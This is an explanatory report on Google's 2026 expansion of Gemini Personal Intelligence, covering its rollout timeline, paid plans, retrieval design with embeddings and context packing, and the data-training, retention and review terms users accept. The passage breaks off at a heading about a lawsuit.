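# Google's April 2026 Expansion of Gemini Personal Intelligence

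## What Personal Intelligence is and what Google announced in April 2026

Personal Intelligence is an opt-in feature that lets Gemini, Google's AI assistant, draw on a person's email, photos, searches and other Google data when it answers. On 14 April 2026 Google opened the feature to paying subscribers of the Gemini app in most of the world, in every language the app supports. It excluded the European Economic Area (the EU member states with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026) quotes Google as saying that people without a subscription would get access "in the next few weeks".

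Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president who oversees the Gemini app, introduced Personal Intelligence on 14 January 2026 as a beta, a public version that Google was still testing. It was first available to Americans with one of the two more expensive subscriptions. Woodward (2026) explained in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Google wanted to learn from a small group before expanding to more countries and to free users over time. The feature works only with personal Google accounts, not those managed by a company or school. It is off until the user turns it on and chooses which apps Gemini may read.

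The April expansion included AI Plus, the cheapest subscription, which Google did not yet sell in the US when the test began. Arab News' *Google launches Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app across Arab region* (2026) reported the same terms for the Arab world that day, with access at once for all three paid plans and in the coming weeks for free users. Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* agrees on the plans and the excluded countries but puts the US release in March, which is when free users there began to get the feature. US subscribers had had it since January. The mistake is easy to make because Google uses the name Personal Intelligence in several products and has released it separately in each.

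### One name, three products

The Gemini app is Google's AI assistant. A person types or speaks a request, and a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) writes the answer. The app runs on the web, Android phones and iPhones, and Google added a Mac version the day after the April expansion.

AI Mode is a part of Google Search that answers a search with written text and lets the user ask follow-up questions. It uses query fan-out, which the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as splitting a request into sub-topics and researching each one with many machine-written searches. With Personal Intelligence turned on, those searches can extend to the user's mailbox and photo library. Google gave the example of a shopper who needs a coat for a trip, where AI Mode could take the destination and month from a flight confirmation in Gmail.

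Gemini in Chrome is an assistant inside Google's web browser. It appears in a panel beside the page and uses that page as context, so the user can ask about an article or compare products without copying anything into the panel.

The three got Personal Intelligence at different times. The Gemini app came first, on 14 January, although Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the app list the launch under 20 January, presumably because the rollout took about a week. AI Mode followed on 22 January, the date of Bloomberg's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Gains Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* (2026) reports that this version was for Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US who search in English, and that it connected only to Gmail and Google Photos. The Gemini app could also use a person's YouTube and Search history.

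Availability again differed between the products in March. On the 17th, Google made the feature free in AI Mode across the US, but only began a gradual rollout to free users in the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome (*Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). 9to5Google also noted this difference. The Chrome assistant was reaching new countries on a separate timetable, and Diaz (2026), in *Gemini in Chrome is on the way*, reported one expansion on 10 June.

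The April expansion applied to the Gemini app. If a subscriber abroad had Personal Intelligence in the app that week, it did not mean that AI Mode would use the same mailbox or that Gemini in Chrome was available in their country.

### The three paid plans

Google sells three AI subscriptions, which combine heavier use of its models with cloud storage and other extras. It launched the cheapest, AI Plus, in other countries in September 2025 and brought it to the US on 27 January 2026 for $7.99 a month (Li, 2026, *Google AI Plus comes to US for $7.99*). In March, SiliconANGLE's *Google expands availability of its Personal Intelligence tool* (2026) listed AI Pro at $19.99 a month and AI Ultra at $249.99, and neither price had changed by the April expansion.

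Five weeks later, at its developer conference on 19 May, Google (2026) introduced a second Ultra plan at $100 a month and cut the price of the existing one from $250 to $200 without changing its capabilities. Axios' *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* reported the same prices. In June, Google lowered the price of AI Plus to about $5 and raised its storage from 200 to 400 gigabytes. Schenck (2026), in *Google's most affordable AI plan just got much more tempting*, expected similar cuts to local prices in other countries. The September column below is based on Google's online plan page from that month.

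| Plan | US price per month, 14 April 2026 | US price per month, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus | $7.99 | $4.99 |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | $19.99 |
| AI Ultra, lower tier | not yet on sale | $99.99 |
| AI Ultra, upper tier | $249.99 | $199.99 |

Subscribers pay largely for more usage. In September, AI Plus allowed twice as much use as a free account, and AI Pro allowed four times as much. The two Ultra tiers allowed five and twenty times as much as Pro, so the most expensive plan allowed eighty times as much as a free account. Since May, Google has measured usage by computing effort instead of the number of prompts, so a personal question that requires the model to search years of email probably uses more of the allowance than an ordinary question.

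The plans also differ in which models they offer. *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* (Sharma, 2026) reports that from 13 November 2026, AI Plus subscribers can no longer select Google's larger models, which share the name Pro with one of the plans, in the Gemini app or AI Mode. They keep the smaller Flash models. Personal Intelligence should still work for them, since Google launched it for every model on the app's menu, though a smaller model may answer complicated personal questions less well.

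Paying for a plan does not guarantee access to Personal Intelligence. AI Plus went on sale in the United Kingdom and Switzerland on the same January day as in the US, but subscribers in those two countries still did not get the feature in April.

### Tokens, context windows and connected apps

A language model reads text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Gemini 3, the family of models behind Personal Intelligence at its launch, has a context window of one million tokens, which Google equates with about 1,500 pages of text.

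The model's context window holds the equivalent of 1,500 pages, which is large for a single document but small compared with a person's digital data. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical account of the feature, that email and photos alone often exceed the window "by orders of magnitude". If a user's data were a hundred times the size of the window, it would fill the equivalent of 150,000 pages. The model cannot read all of it before answering, so for each question the system has to find the small relevant part and condense it, a step Google calls context packing.

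Connected apps are the Google services that a user has allowed Gemini to read. One tap during setup links Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, though the user can choose a smaller set. By March, Gemini could connect to more than a dozen services, including Drive, Maps and Google's travel-booking tools, SiliconANGLE reported. Since May, Google has also used the term for other companies' services, such as the restaurant-booking site OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart. Those connections are mainly for booking or ordering through Gemini.

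### Personalization at Google before 2026

Google had tailored its products to individual users for years, but mostly one product at a time. In Venkatachary's example, someone who searched for "running shoes" might see the brands they usually preferred. The same person would still open Gmail to look up a flight reservation and scroll through Google Photos to find a holiday picture.

The Gemini app connected some of this in stages. From November 2024, subscribers could ask it to remember facts about them. In February 2025, it began to use their past chats, so new conversations could build on old ones. Users could also type @Gmail in a request to have Gemini look in their mailbox. This worked across products, but users had to know which product held the answer and name it.

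Two experiments from 13 March 2025 were closer to the later feature than the launch publicity suggests. In one, Gemini checked whether the user's Search history could improve the answer to each request, so the user did not have to judge its relevance. But this experiment covered only one source, and the user first had to select "Personalization (experimental)" from the model menu. The other experiment let a model use several apps, including Calendar, Photos and Maps, within one request. Google's example spelled out the steps: search YouTube for cooking tutorials, save the ingredients to a shopping list, and find nearby grocery stores.

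Gemini could already access personal data and use several apps at once before January 2026. The change was that Gemini, rather than the user, could now choose which source to use. Bloomberg's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) stressed the word "proactively" in its headline, which seems the right emphasis. Google made the same distinction in its settings. People who had already linked apps to Gemini kept those links, but only for limited uses such as basic retrieval, until they chose to switch to Personal Intelligence. Meta had given its own assistant a similar feature in 2025.

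### One question, before and after

Suppose a driver asks, "What size are my tyres?" The web lists tyre sizes for practically every car, but not which car the driver owns.

Before 2026 the driver had to supply the car's exact model and year when asking for the tyre size. If they did not remember them, they could search Gmail for the purchase papers or look through Photos for a picture of the car. Typing @Gmail in the Gemini app let them search their email without opening the mailbox, but it did not help if the only clue was in a photo.

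With Personal Intelligence, the driver asks once. Gemini has to work out that the answer depends on a personal fact, search the connected apps to identify the car, and then look up the specification. If the search finds nothing, Gemini can ask the driver.

Woodward gives an example from personal experience. While waiting in line at a tyre shop, Woodward did not know the tyre size for a 2019 Honda minivan and asked Gemini. Woodward concedes that any chatbot can now find such specifications, but Gemini also suggested one option for daily driving and another for all weathers, with ratings and prices for each, and referred to family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos. When Woodward needed the van's licence plate number at the counter, Gemini read it off a photo. It also identified the exact version of the van by searching Gmail.

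Google names two strengths of the feature, retrieving specific details and reasoning across sources, and the story shows both. The model retrieves the plate number from a single photo. To recommend tyres, it has to infer something about the family's driving from their holiday pictures, because no email or photo contains the answer. That inference is more likely to be wrong than a plate number copied from a clear photo.

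The story shows what Google wants the feature to do, but it is weak evidence of how often the feature succeeds. It is an executive's account of their own product, and Google used a tyre question again in a demonstration video for the April expansion.

When Gemini chooses the sources itself, the user may also not know where an answer came from, as they would after typing @Gmail. Gemini could mistake a photo of a hire car for the family's own car, and the reply might sound just as confident. Google partly addresses this by having Gemini try to name or explain the sources it used, and the user can ask when it does not.

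### The main steps of 2026

- 14 January: Google launches Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US.
- 22 January: American Pro and Ultra subscribers get it in AI Mode.
- 17 March: It becomes free in AI Mode in the US, and a rollout to free American users starts in the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome.
- 14 April: Paying users of the Gemini app get it in most of the world, but not in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
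- 19 May: Google announces two additions for American subscribers: Daily Brief, a morning digest of mail, calendar and chats, and Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks.
- 29 June: Images that Gemini generates from a user's own data become free in the US, reports Bonggolto (2026), in *Gemini's smartest image feature is no longer locked behind a paywall*.
- 9 September: Daily Brief starts to reach Americans without a subscription, reports Gangwar (2026), in *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users*.
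- 17 November: Tasks, the new name for Spark, becomes free in six countries, announces Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*.
- 3 December: Tasks is expanding to 184 more markets while Europe waits, reports Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*.

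## How Gemini finds the personal data it needs

Personal Intelligence has to search a user's data before the model can answer because the data is often too large for the context window. Venkatachary outlined this design in January 2026 but gave little engineering detail. Google's retrieval papers explain the most technical part.

### The size of the problem

A user with 50,000 emails of 300 tokens (about 225 words) each would have 15 million tokens of email. That is fifteen times Gemini 3's context window of one million tokens, not counting photos. About 3,300 of those emails would fill the window.

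Venkatachary's account suggests a hundredfold gap. A mailbox would need over 330,000 such emails to produce that gap alone, so photos, videos and long attachments probably make up much of the difference.

A bigger context window would only partly help, because a model that could hold all 15 million tokens would still have to process them for every question. That would be slow and expensive when the user only wants a hotel address.

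### From the question to the answer

Google built new software for the search, which it calls the Personal Intelligence engine. The model sends the engine a request, and the engine retrieves data from the connected apps. Google designed the same engine to serve both the Gemini app and Search. A personal question goes through five steps:

1. Gemini checks whether personal data would improve the answer.
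2. If so, the model calls search tools. A tool call is a short instruction that a language model writes for another program to carry out, such as a search of recent emails for hotel bookings.
3. The engine searches the connected apps, several at once if necessary, and returns items that may be relevant.
4. Context packing reduces these candidates to a selection that fits in the context window.
5. The model reasons over the selection and writes the answer.

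In its initial check, Gemini considers the user's standing instructions, past chats and connected apps, according to Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*. The wording of a question doesn't always show whether personal data would help. "Why does my bread collapse?" contains the word "my" but can be answered without the user's email, while Gemini might answer "Plan a weekend in Lisbon" better if it knew where the user stayed last time. If Gemini wrongly treats a question as general, the user gets a generic answer. If it wrongly treats a question as personal, the user waits longer and may get an over-personalized answer, made worse by an irrelevant personal fact.

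Venkatachary writes that the model runs its searches "agentically", meaning it chooses them itself instead of following a fixed script. This should let it use the result of one search in the next.

Context packing condenses personal data as well as selecting it, so the model may receive a summary instead of the original emails. Venkatachary's reference to "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help answer a request supports this reading. Early press reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Personal Intelligence personalization tool for Gemini* (2026) and Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026), described context packing mainly as selection.

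Suppose the engine finds forty restaurant bookings. At 300 tokens each, they would take up 12,000 tokens, a little over 1 percent of the context window. A summary such as "usually books Thai food for two" would take about ten tokens. The model can process the summary faster, but the summary would leave out, for example, that a colleague chose the restaurant for half of those dinners.

### Finding an email by its meaning

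The simplest way to search a mailbox is to match words, but this often fails when the question and the email use different words. A booking confirmation from the Seaview Inn might not contain the words "restaurant" or "hotel", so a word search for "restaurants near my hotel" could miss it and return a restaurant newsletter instead.

Dense retrieval compares meanings instead. An embedding model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Venkatachary cites Google's Gemini Embedding model as an example of the research behind the engine's retrieval.

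In *Gemini Embedding*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how they built that model by adapting Gemini to produce embeddings instead of text. The model splits a text into tokens and calculates a list of numbers for each one. It then averages those lists and converts the average into one list of 3,072 numbers.

To compare two embeddings, x and y, Lee and colleagues use cosine similarity:

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

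The top of the fraction, x · y, multiplies each number in x by the matching number in y and adds the results. The length of x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means the two texts are closer in meaning.

A made-up example shows how the formula ranks emails. It uses three numbers per text instead of 3,072, and each number has a plain meaning, unlike the numbers in real embeddings.

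| Text | Lodging | Food | Travel plans | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: "restaurants near my hotel" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hotel confirmation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Restaurant newsletter | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

For the hotel confirmation, the top of the fraction is (2 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 8, and the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89. For the newsletter, the top is (2 × 0) + (2 × 4) + (1 × 0), which is also 8, but the similarity is only 8 / (3 × 4) = 0.67. The confirmation therefore ranks first. The newsletter has the highest number for food, but it matches only one part of the question.

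The system has to consider dates as well as similarity of meaning to identify the hotel the user has in mind. A confirmation from last year's trip would score almost the same on similarity as one for next week.

Lee and colleagues trained the model on pairs of a query and a text that answers it. Training raised each query's similarity to its answer relative to its similarity to the other texts in the same batch. They also added hard negatives, texts that resemble the right answer but do not answer the query. They found these by retrieving the texts closest to each query with an early version of the model, using Gemini to grade them, and keeping the lowest-graded ones. In a mailbox search for a hotel booking, an advertisement from the hotel chain would be a similar wrong result.

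Software can calculate embeddings in advance. The 50,000 emails in the earlier example would yield about 154 million numbers, and an ordinary computer can compare a question with all of them in a fraction of a second, without a language model rereading any email. Lee and colleagues also trained the embedding model so that the first 768 numbers of each embedding work as a shorter embedding, which would cut the total to a quarter.

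In Google's tests, Gemini Embedding scored 67.7 on the retrieval tasks of a large multilingual benchmark, while the next best of the twelve leading models listed scored 60.8. On a test of retrieval across languages, it scored 90.4, against 68.8 for the better of two competitors. Retrieval across languages matters because Google released Personal Intelligence in every language the Gemini app supports, and a user may ask in Hindi about a booking that arrived in English. But the benchmarks do not use private mailboxes, which contain many near-identical receipts and reminders, so the scores are weak evidence of how often Personal Intelligence finds the right email.

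### Finding photos and videos

The 2025 embedding model handles only text, while Personal Intelligence also searches photos and videos. Google Photos already had a search function, which the engine may have used at launch.

Google has since developed an embedding model that covers both. Choi and Duerig (2026) announced it in *Gemini Embedding 2* on 10 March, five weeks before the April expansion. It represents text, images, video and audio in the same space, so the cosine formula can compare a typed question directly with a photo. "My car's licence plate" could then match a picture of the car that has no caption.

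*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the model, reports how often the model ranked the correct image first for a given description. It did so 62.9 percent of the time on MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photos, and 93.4 percent on DOCCI, which has longer and more detailed captions. People usually ask short questions, which are closer to the MSCOCO captions. But the MSCOCO test accepts only one image, while a driver looking for a plate number can use any clear photo of the car.

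Google's developer page *Gemini Embedding 2 model* lists a maximum input of 8,192 tokens for the model. A typical email fits within that limit, but software would have to split a long attachment into parts. Google has not confirmed that Personal Intelligence uses this model.

### Google's restaurant example

Venkatachary illustrates the whole process with a request for restaurants near the user's hotel on an upcoming trip. The request doesn't include the name of the hotel or the city, so Gemini has to find both in the user's data.

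The model first looks for the trip in recent emails. It also searches for related information, such as past restaurant reservations, to learn what the user likes. Venkatachary lists the facts that go into the answer but does not match every fact to an app. For the unmatched facts, the table lists the most likely source.

| Fact | App | Is the source stated or inferred? | Use in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
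| Hotel and travel dates | Gmail | Stated for the trip as a whole | Sets the area and the days |
| Flight arrival time | Gmail | Inferred | Rules out an early dinner on the first evening |
| Past restaurant bookings | Gmail | Inferred | Suggests cuisine and price |
| Places saved for later | Google Maps | Inferred | Adds restaurants the user already wanted to try |
| Other signs of taste | Photos, Search, YouTube, past Gemini chats | Stated as a group | Helps choose between similar restaurants |

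In SiliconANGLE's example, Gemini looks for restaurant reservations in the user's inbox, which supports the inference about past bookings. These personal sources don't list every restaurant near the hotel, so Gemini also needs public information, presumably from Search or Maps.

Gemini needs the hotel's address before it can look for restaurants nearby, but it can search for the user's tastes while it finds the address. Once it has both, context packing puts the address, the arrival time and a selection or summary of past meals into the context window, so the model can consider them together. If the flight lands at half past seven in the evening and the user often books Thai food, a Thai restaurant near the hotel that serves until ten would be a good choice for the first night.

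Gemini is also more likely to get a question wrong when the answer draws on several facts. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of three facts, it would find all three only 73 percent of the time. Some errors matter more than others. Gemini can still suggest nearby restaurants without the user's past bookings, but the whole list is useless if it has the wrong hotel.

### Speed and depth

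Searching several apps and reasoning over the results takes time, so Gemini skips personalization for general questions to answer them faster. For personal questions, the app may show "Personalizing" or "Personal Intelligence" while the user waits. Google has not published typical waiting times for either kind of question.

At launch, the app's model menu offered Fast, Thinking and Pro, and users of Thinking or Pro could select "Answer now" for a quicker reply. Venkatachary does not explain whether Gemini then stops searching or only shortens its reasoning. In the restaurant example, if Gemini stopped searching early, it might suggest places near the hotel without considering the user's tastes. With shorter reasoning, it could have all the facts but overlook the late arrival.

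Google added another control in October 2026. *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels* (Li, 2026) reports that all users were getting a choice of how much effort the model makes. Google's help page *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* lists three levels: low, medium and high. Higher effort gives more thorough answers but uses more of the user's allowance.

### Gemini 3 and its successors

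Google and the press described Personal Intelligence as powered by Gemini 3, which is a family of models. The feature works with every model in the app's menu, and in January all of them belonged to that family. Fast and Thinking both used Gemini 3 Flash, while Pro used the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

The engine is separate from the model, so Google can replace one without rebuilding the other. In late November 2026, the product page still said the feature works with every model in the menu, which by then included several Gemini 4 models.

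Google replaced 3 Pro with 3.1 Pro in February, so subscribers who got Personal Intelligence in April would have used 3 Flash or 3.1 Pro. Google then released new Flash versions almost every month (Mehta, 2026, *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*). The larger model stayed the same until October, when Gemini 4 began to arrive.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got it in the Gemini app |
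|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Everyone, with higher limits for AI Pro and Ultra |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Everyone |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Everyone |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | AI Pro and Ultra |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | AI Ultra |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyone, but only through automatic selection for free users |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | AI Pro and Ultra |

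Mehta also mentions Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September. The October entry comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that Carbon also reached AI Mode, so the most expensive plans have the most capable model in both products.

On 9 October, Google removed free users' ability to switch models. Their menu now offers only "Auto", which at first gave them Flash-Lite, the smallest model. Google recommends Flash-Lite for everyday tasks such as summaries and brainstorming, and Pro for complex problems. A request that combines a hotel booking, a flight and years of restaurant visits is probably closer to a complex problem.

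Hydrogen improved free users' access to capable models a month later. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a fast model for everyday use. According to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, the system decides from each prompt whether a free user gets it. The report also gives Google's scores on a general intelligence index, 51 for Hydrogen and 50 for Argon. Free users can therefore sometimes get a model about as capable as Argon, which Google reserved for AI Pro and Ultra in October, but they cannot choose when.

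Gemini still needs context packing. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the context windows of Hydrogen and Neon are both still one million tokens. A newer model may write better searches and make better use of the results, but it cannot use an email that the engine does not return.

### What Google has not published

Google has not explained how the engine ranks the items it finds. Cosine similarity could order the emails, but a useful ranking also has to account for dates and compare different kinds of data, such as an email and a photo. Google also has not disclosed how many items context packing usually keeps. When an answer omits an important fact, outsiders cannot tell whether the engine failed to find it or the model did not use it.

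It is also unclear what Google stores between questions. Gemini keeps past chats and standing instructions, which users can see and manage. The engine might also keep embeddings of emails and photos, since recalculating 50,000 of them for every question would be slow, and it could maintain a summary of the user's tastes. Both would help with the long-term aim Venkatachary describes, "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction". But Google has not confirmed that it stores either, or explained how soon a deleted email would disappear from them.

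Google has given no accuracy figures for Personal Intelligence. Venkatachary acknowledges that the engine sometimes misses relevant information but does not estimate how often. The most useful figures would be how often the engine finds the items needed to answer a personal question, and how often Gemini then answers correctly. Separate figures for questions about single facts and questions that combine several sources would show whether the restaurant example is typical.

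## What users agree to when they connect their apps

A user who turns on Personal Intelligence gives Gemini access to their apps and allows Google to train AI models on some of what Gemini finds there. The user cannot get the personal answers without allowing the training, because Google's March 2026 setup instructions require a setting called Keep Activity, which also lets Google train on the user's chats.

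### Turning the feature on and off

Personal Intelligence stays off until the user accepts an invitation in the app or turns it on in the settings. Some apps can only be connected as a group, although Woodward promised at launch that users would "decide exactly which apps to connect". In March there were four switches: Google Workspace, Google Photos, Search services and YouTube. The Workspace switch covers Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Chat, Meet and several other services, according to the June 2026 version of Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*. Someone who only wants Gemini to find hotel bookings in Gmail also has to give it access to their Drive files and chat messages.

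Some apps require users to turn on additional settings. To connect Photos, users have to turn on Face Groups, which sorts pictures by the people in them, and tell Google which face is theirs. They also have to let Google estimate where pictures were taken when the location is missing. To connect Search data, they have to let Google record their web and app activity, and to connect YouTube data, they need YouTube history turned on. People who had switched these settings off for privacy must switch them back on to get the full feature.

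When a user starts to set up Personal Intelligence, Google turns off any app connections they made before 2026 and asks them to choose again. But if a user turns Keep Activity off and later turns it back on, Gemini regains access to the apps they had connected before, according to the 19 May version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

Once the feature is on, users can limit it in several ways. Google described these controls between March and June 2026.

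| Control | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off Personal Intelligence for one chat | Gemini ignores connected apps, past chats and standing instructions | Google still saves the chat and can use it to personalize others; the next chat starts with the feature on |
| "Try without personalization" | Gemini rewrites an answer without personal data | The setting for later chats stays the same |
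| Temporary chat | No personalization and no training | Google keeps the chat for 72 hours |
| Disconnect an app | Gemini stops searching it | Information from the app stays in earlier chats |
| Turn off Keep Activity | Google stops training on future chats, unless the user sends feedback | Personal Intelligence no longer works |

To make Gemini forget a single fact, a user has to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from, because Gemini could otherwise find it again in either place. If the fact came from an email, the user has to disconnect all of Workspace. The user could delete the email instead, but Google warns that Gemini's answers may not reflect the deletion for days.

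Users can check an answer against the sources Gemini names and correct it in the chat. By late October, Google had also given eligible users a memory summary, a page where they can read, edit and delete what Gemini has inferred about them.

### What Google trains on

Google's descriptions of the training became more detailed over time. On 14 January, Woodward wrote that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library" and that Google trains on "limited info", such as prompts and responses. In the technical paper from the same month, Venkatachary added to that list the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini uses to answer. According to the June help page, when an email or file is short, or especially relevant to the question, "the summary may just be the email or file".

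In Woodward's example, Gemini read the minivan's number plate off a photo. Google says it does not train on the photo, but can train on the question, the reply, and information about how the model produced the reply. Because the reply contains the plate number, Google has to remove or disguise the number first. Woodward says Google trains its systems to understand that they can find a plate number when a user asks, not to learn the number itself.

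If the filter works, the training data might contain a question about a number plate and a reply with the number blanked out. If the filter misses the number, the number enters the training data even though the photo does not. Google has not published how often its filters fail.

Suppose Gemini found the van's exact version in a two-line email from the dealer. An excerpt could be the whole email, and under the June terms Google could train on it after taking steps to reduce the personal information. Google's claim that it does not train directly on the inbox is therefore accurate but easy to misread, because it means only that Google does not feed the entire mailbox into training. If Gemini draws on 100 of a user's 50,000 emails in a year, the other 49,900 stay out of training, but the 100 are probably among the more useful or important.

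Press coverage differed on whether Google trains on personal information from connected apps. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* said Google trains only on prompts, which is wrong under the terms above. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* quoted the passage about summaries and excerpts and correctly concluded that parts of a user's data may reach the model through their conversations.

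Before training, Google either takes steps to reduce personal information or applies techniques such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's records. A training method M satisfies the limit if, for every set of possible outcomes S:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 percent. At ε = 5, it can multiply the probability by as much as 148. The help page gives no value for ε. Google presents differential privacy as one option, so it may not apply the technique to this data. Google also makes an exception to these protections when it needs to address abuse or harm.

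The terms also depend on where the user asks the question. In *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026), published on 7 April, a week before the expansion, Google promised that it does not train Gemini on personal emails and that Gemini in Gmail does not retain the user's data. That promise concerns the assistant inside Gmail. If a user asks that assistant to summarize a letter from their landlord, Google does not train on the letter, but it may train on an excerpt if they ask the Gemini app about the same letter.

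Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* similarly rules out using personal Photos data to train generative models outside Google Photos, but warns that the policies of Google's other services may differ. Ars Technica's *The hidden cost of Google's AI defaults and the illusion of choice* (30 April 2026) found that how much data Gemini retains depends on how a person accesses it. A user would have to read several policies to know which promise applies to a given question.

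### Retention and human review

The periods below come from the 13 October version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers of 26 October. The periods were the same on 19 May.

| Data | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chats with Keep Activity on | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chats and chats with Keep Activity off | 72 hours |
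| Chats that human reviewers have read | Up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
| Reviewed feedback and the chats and files that go with it | Up to three years |
| Standing instructions to Gemini | Until the user deletes them |
| Information about how often a person uses Gemini | Until the user deletes their Google account |

If a user deletes an email from Gmail, any excerpt that Gemini saved in a chat therefore stays there until the user deletes the chat or it expires. Google can continue to train on the excerpt during that time. Deleting the chat prevents future use unless a reviewer has already read it. Google does not promise to remove what a model has already learned.

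The reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of chats to judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and they suggest better ones. With Personal Intelligence, reviewers can also see excerpts from emails and files, and an excerpt may be the whole email. They do not normally see pictures from Google Photos, but they may see summaries of the pictures and inferences from them.

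Before outside reviewers see a chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account and takes steps to reduce the personal information in it. These steps make the user harder to identify but do not make the text anonymous. An email about an illness in a small town could identify its writer even if it contained no name or address.

Users who submit feedback may expose more of their data to reviewers. Woodward asked users to give bad answers a thumbs down so that Google could correct problems such as over-personalization. But according to the June help page, when a user submits feedback, reviewers may also look at some of their Gmail inbox or Photos library.

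### Advertising

In both May and October, Google said it was not using Gemini chats to show people ads. It did not rule out doing so later, but said it would tell users clearly if that changed. An email excerpt that Gemini uses in an answer becomes part of the chat, so the statement presumably covers it too. Google makes a stronger promise about personal data in Google Photos, which it says it never uses for ads.

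Shopping is an exception. Under the May terms, when a user adds a product to their Google shopping cart from Gemini, Google saves the cart and order data to Google Wallet and may use them for advertising, depending on the user's settings. The same applies to records of Google Pay purchases. Suppose Gemini reads a user's travel emails and recommends hiking boots. Google would not use that conversation for ads, but it could use the cart data if the user added the boots to the cart.

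Connecting an app to Gemini doesn't change the app's own settings. YouTube and Search still personalize what they show according to those settings, with or without Personal Intelligence.

### Objections to the terms

A single decision to connect Gmail can give Gemini access to twenty years of correspondence, most of it written long before anyone could have expected an AI system to read it. Google replies that the feature is optional and reversible, and that the data is already on its servers, so users "don't have to send sensitive data elsewhere". Woodward calls this a key differentiator. It is a fair point against a rival assistant that would need its own copy of the mailbox, but it does not answer the objection to how the data is used, since an email in Gmail would not otherwise have reached Gemini's training data or its reviewers.

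More detailed controls would address much of the objection. Google's instructions describe no way to connect only the past year of email, for example, or to leave out one folder. The company instead advises people not to connect an app if it contains confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see, which would rule out most long-standing mailboxes. Repeated invitations to turn the feature on, which Android Central's writer complained about, also make it less clear that every user who accepts has thought about the terms.

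Other people in a user's data don't get a choice. Google writes that Gemini uses connected apps to form insights about "your relationships, and people in your world", and the data can include contacts' phone numbers, addresses and birthdays. If a friend emails the user about a divorce and the user later asks Gemini what to say, Gemini may draw on the email to answer, and Google may then train on an excerpt. The friend has no setting to prevent this and may not know it happened.

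Google acknowledges that it processes other people's data, for example when a user asks for a summary of a contact's email. Its steps to reduce personal information before training and review should protect the contact as well as the user. Google tells users to get permission before they use someone's face or voice in Gemini, but it gives no similar advice about connecting a mailbox that contains other people's messages. Some laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may let people object to the processing, but they would first have to know about it.

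Gemini can also infer facts that nobody wrote down. Google says on its help page that Gemini may use Photos data to work out a person's interests, relationships and where they have been, partly by linking the person's face to locations and times. Google also acknowledges that the data may concern race, religion or health. For example, photos taken outside the same church on several Sunday mornings could suggest a person's religion.

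Google is more cautious with location data from the user's device. Before saving the location with a chat, Google replaces it with a general area that covers more than three square kilometres and has at least 1,000 users. This step does not remove places that Gemini infers from photos or mentions in an answer.

Google says Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive topics such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks. This safeguard limits what Gemini brings up. Google does not claim that Gemini skips emails from a clinic when it searches, or that it leaves them out of training. Someone who asks for restaurant suggestions should not get an unprompted remark about diabetes, but Gemini may still have read their test results. The safeguard is only a goal, and Google has not published how often Gemini meets it.

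### The lawsuit over Gemini in Gmail

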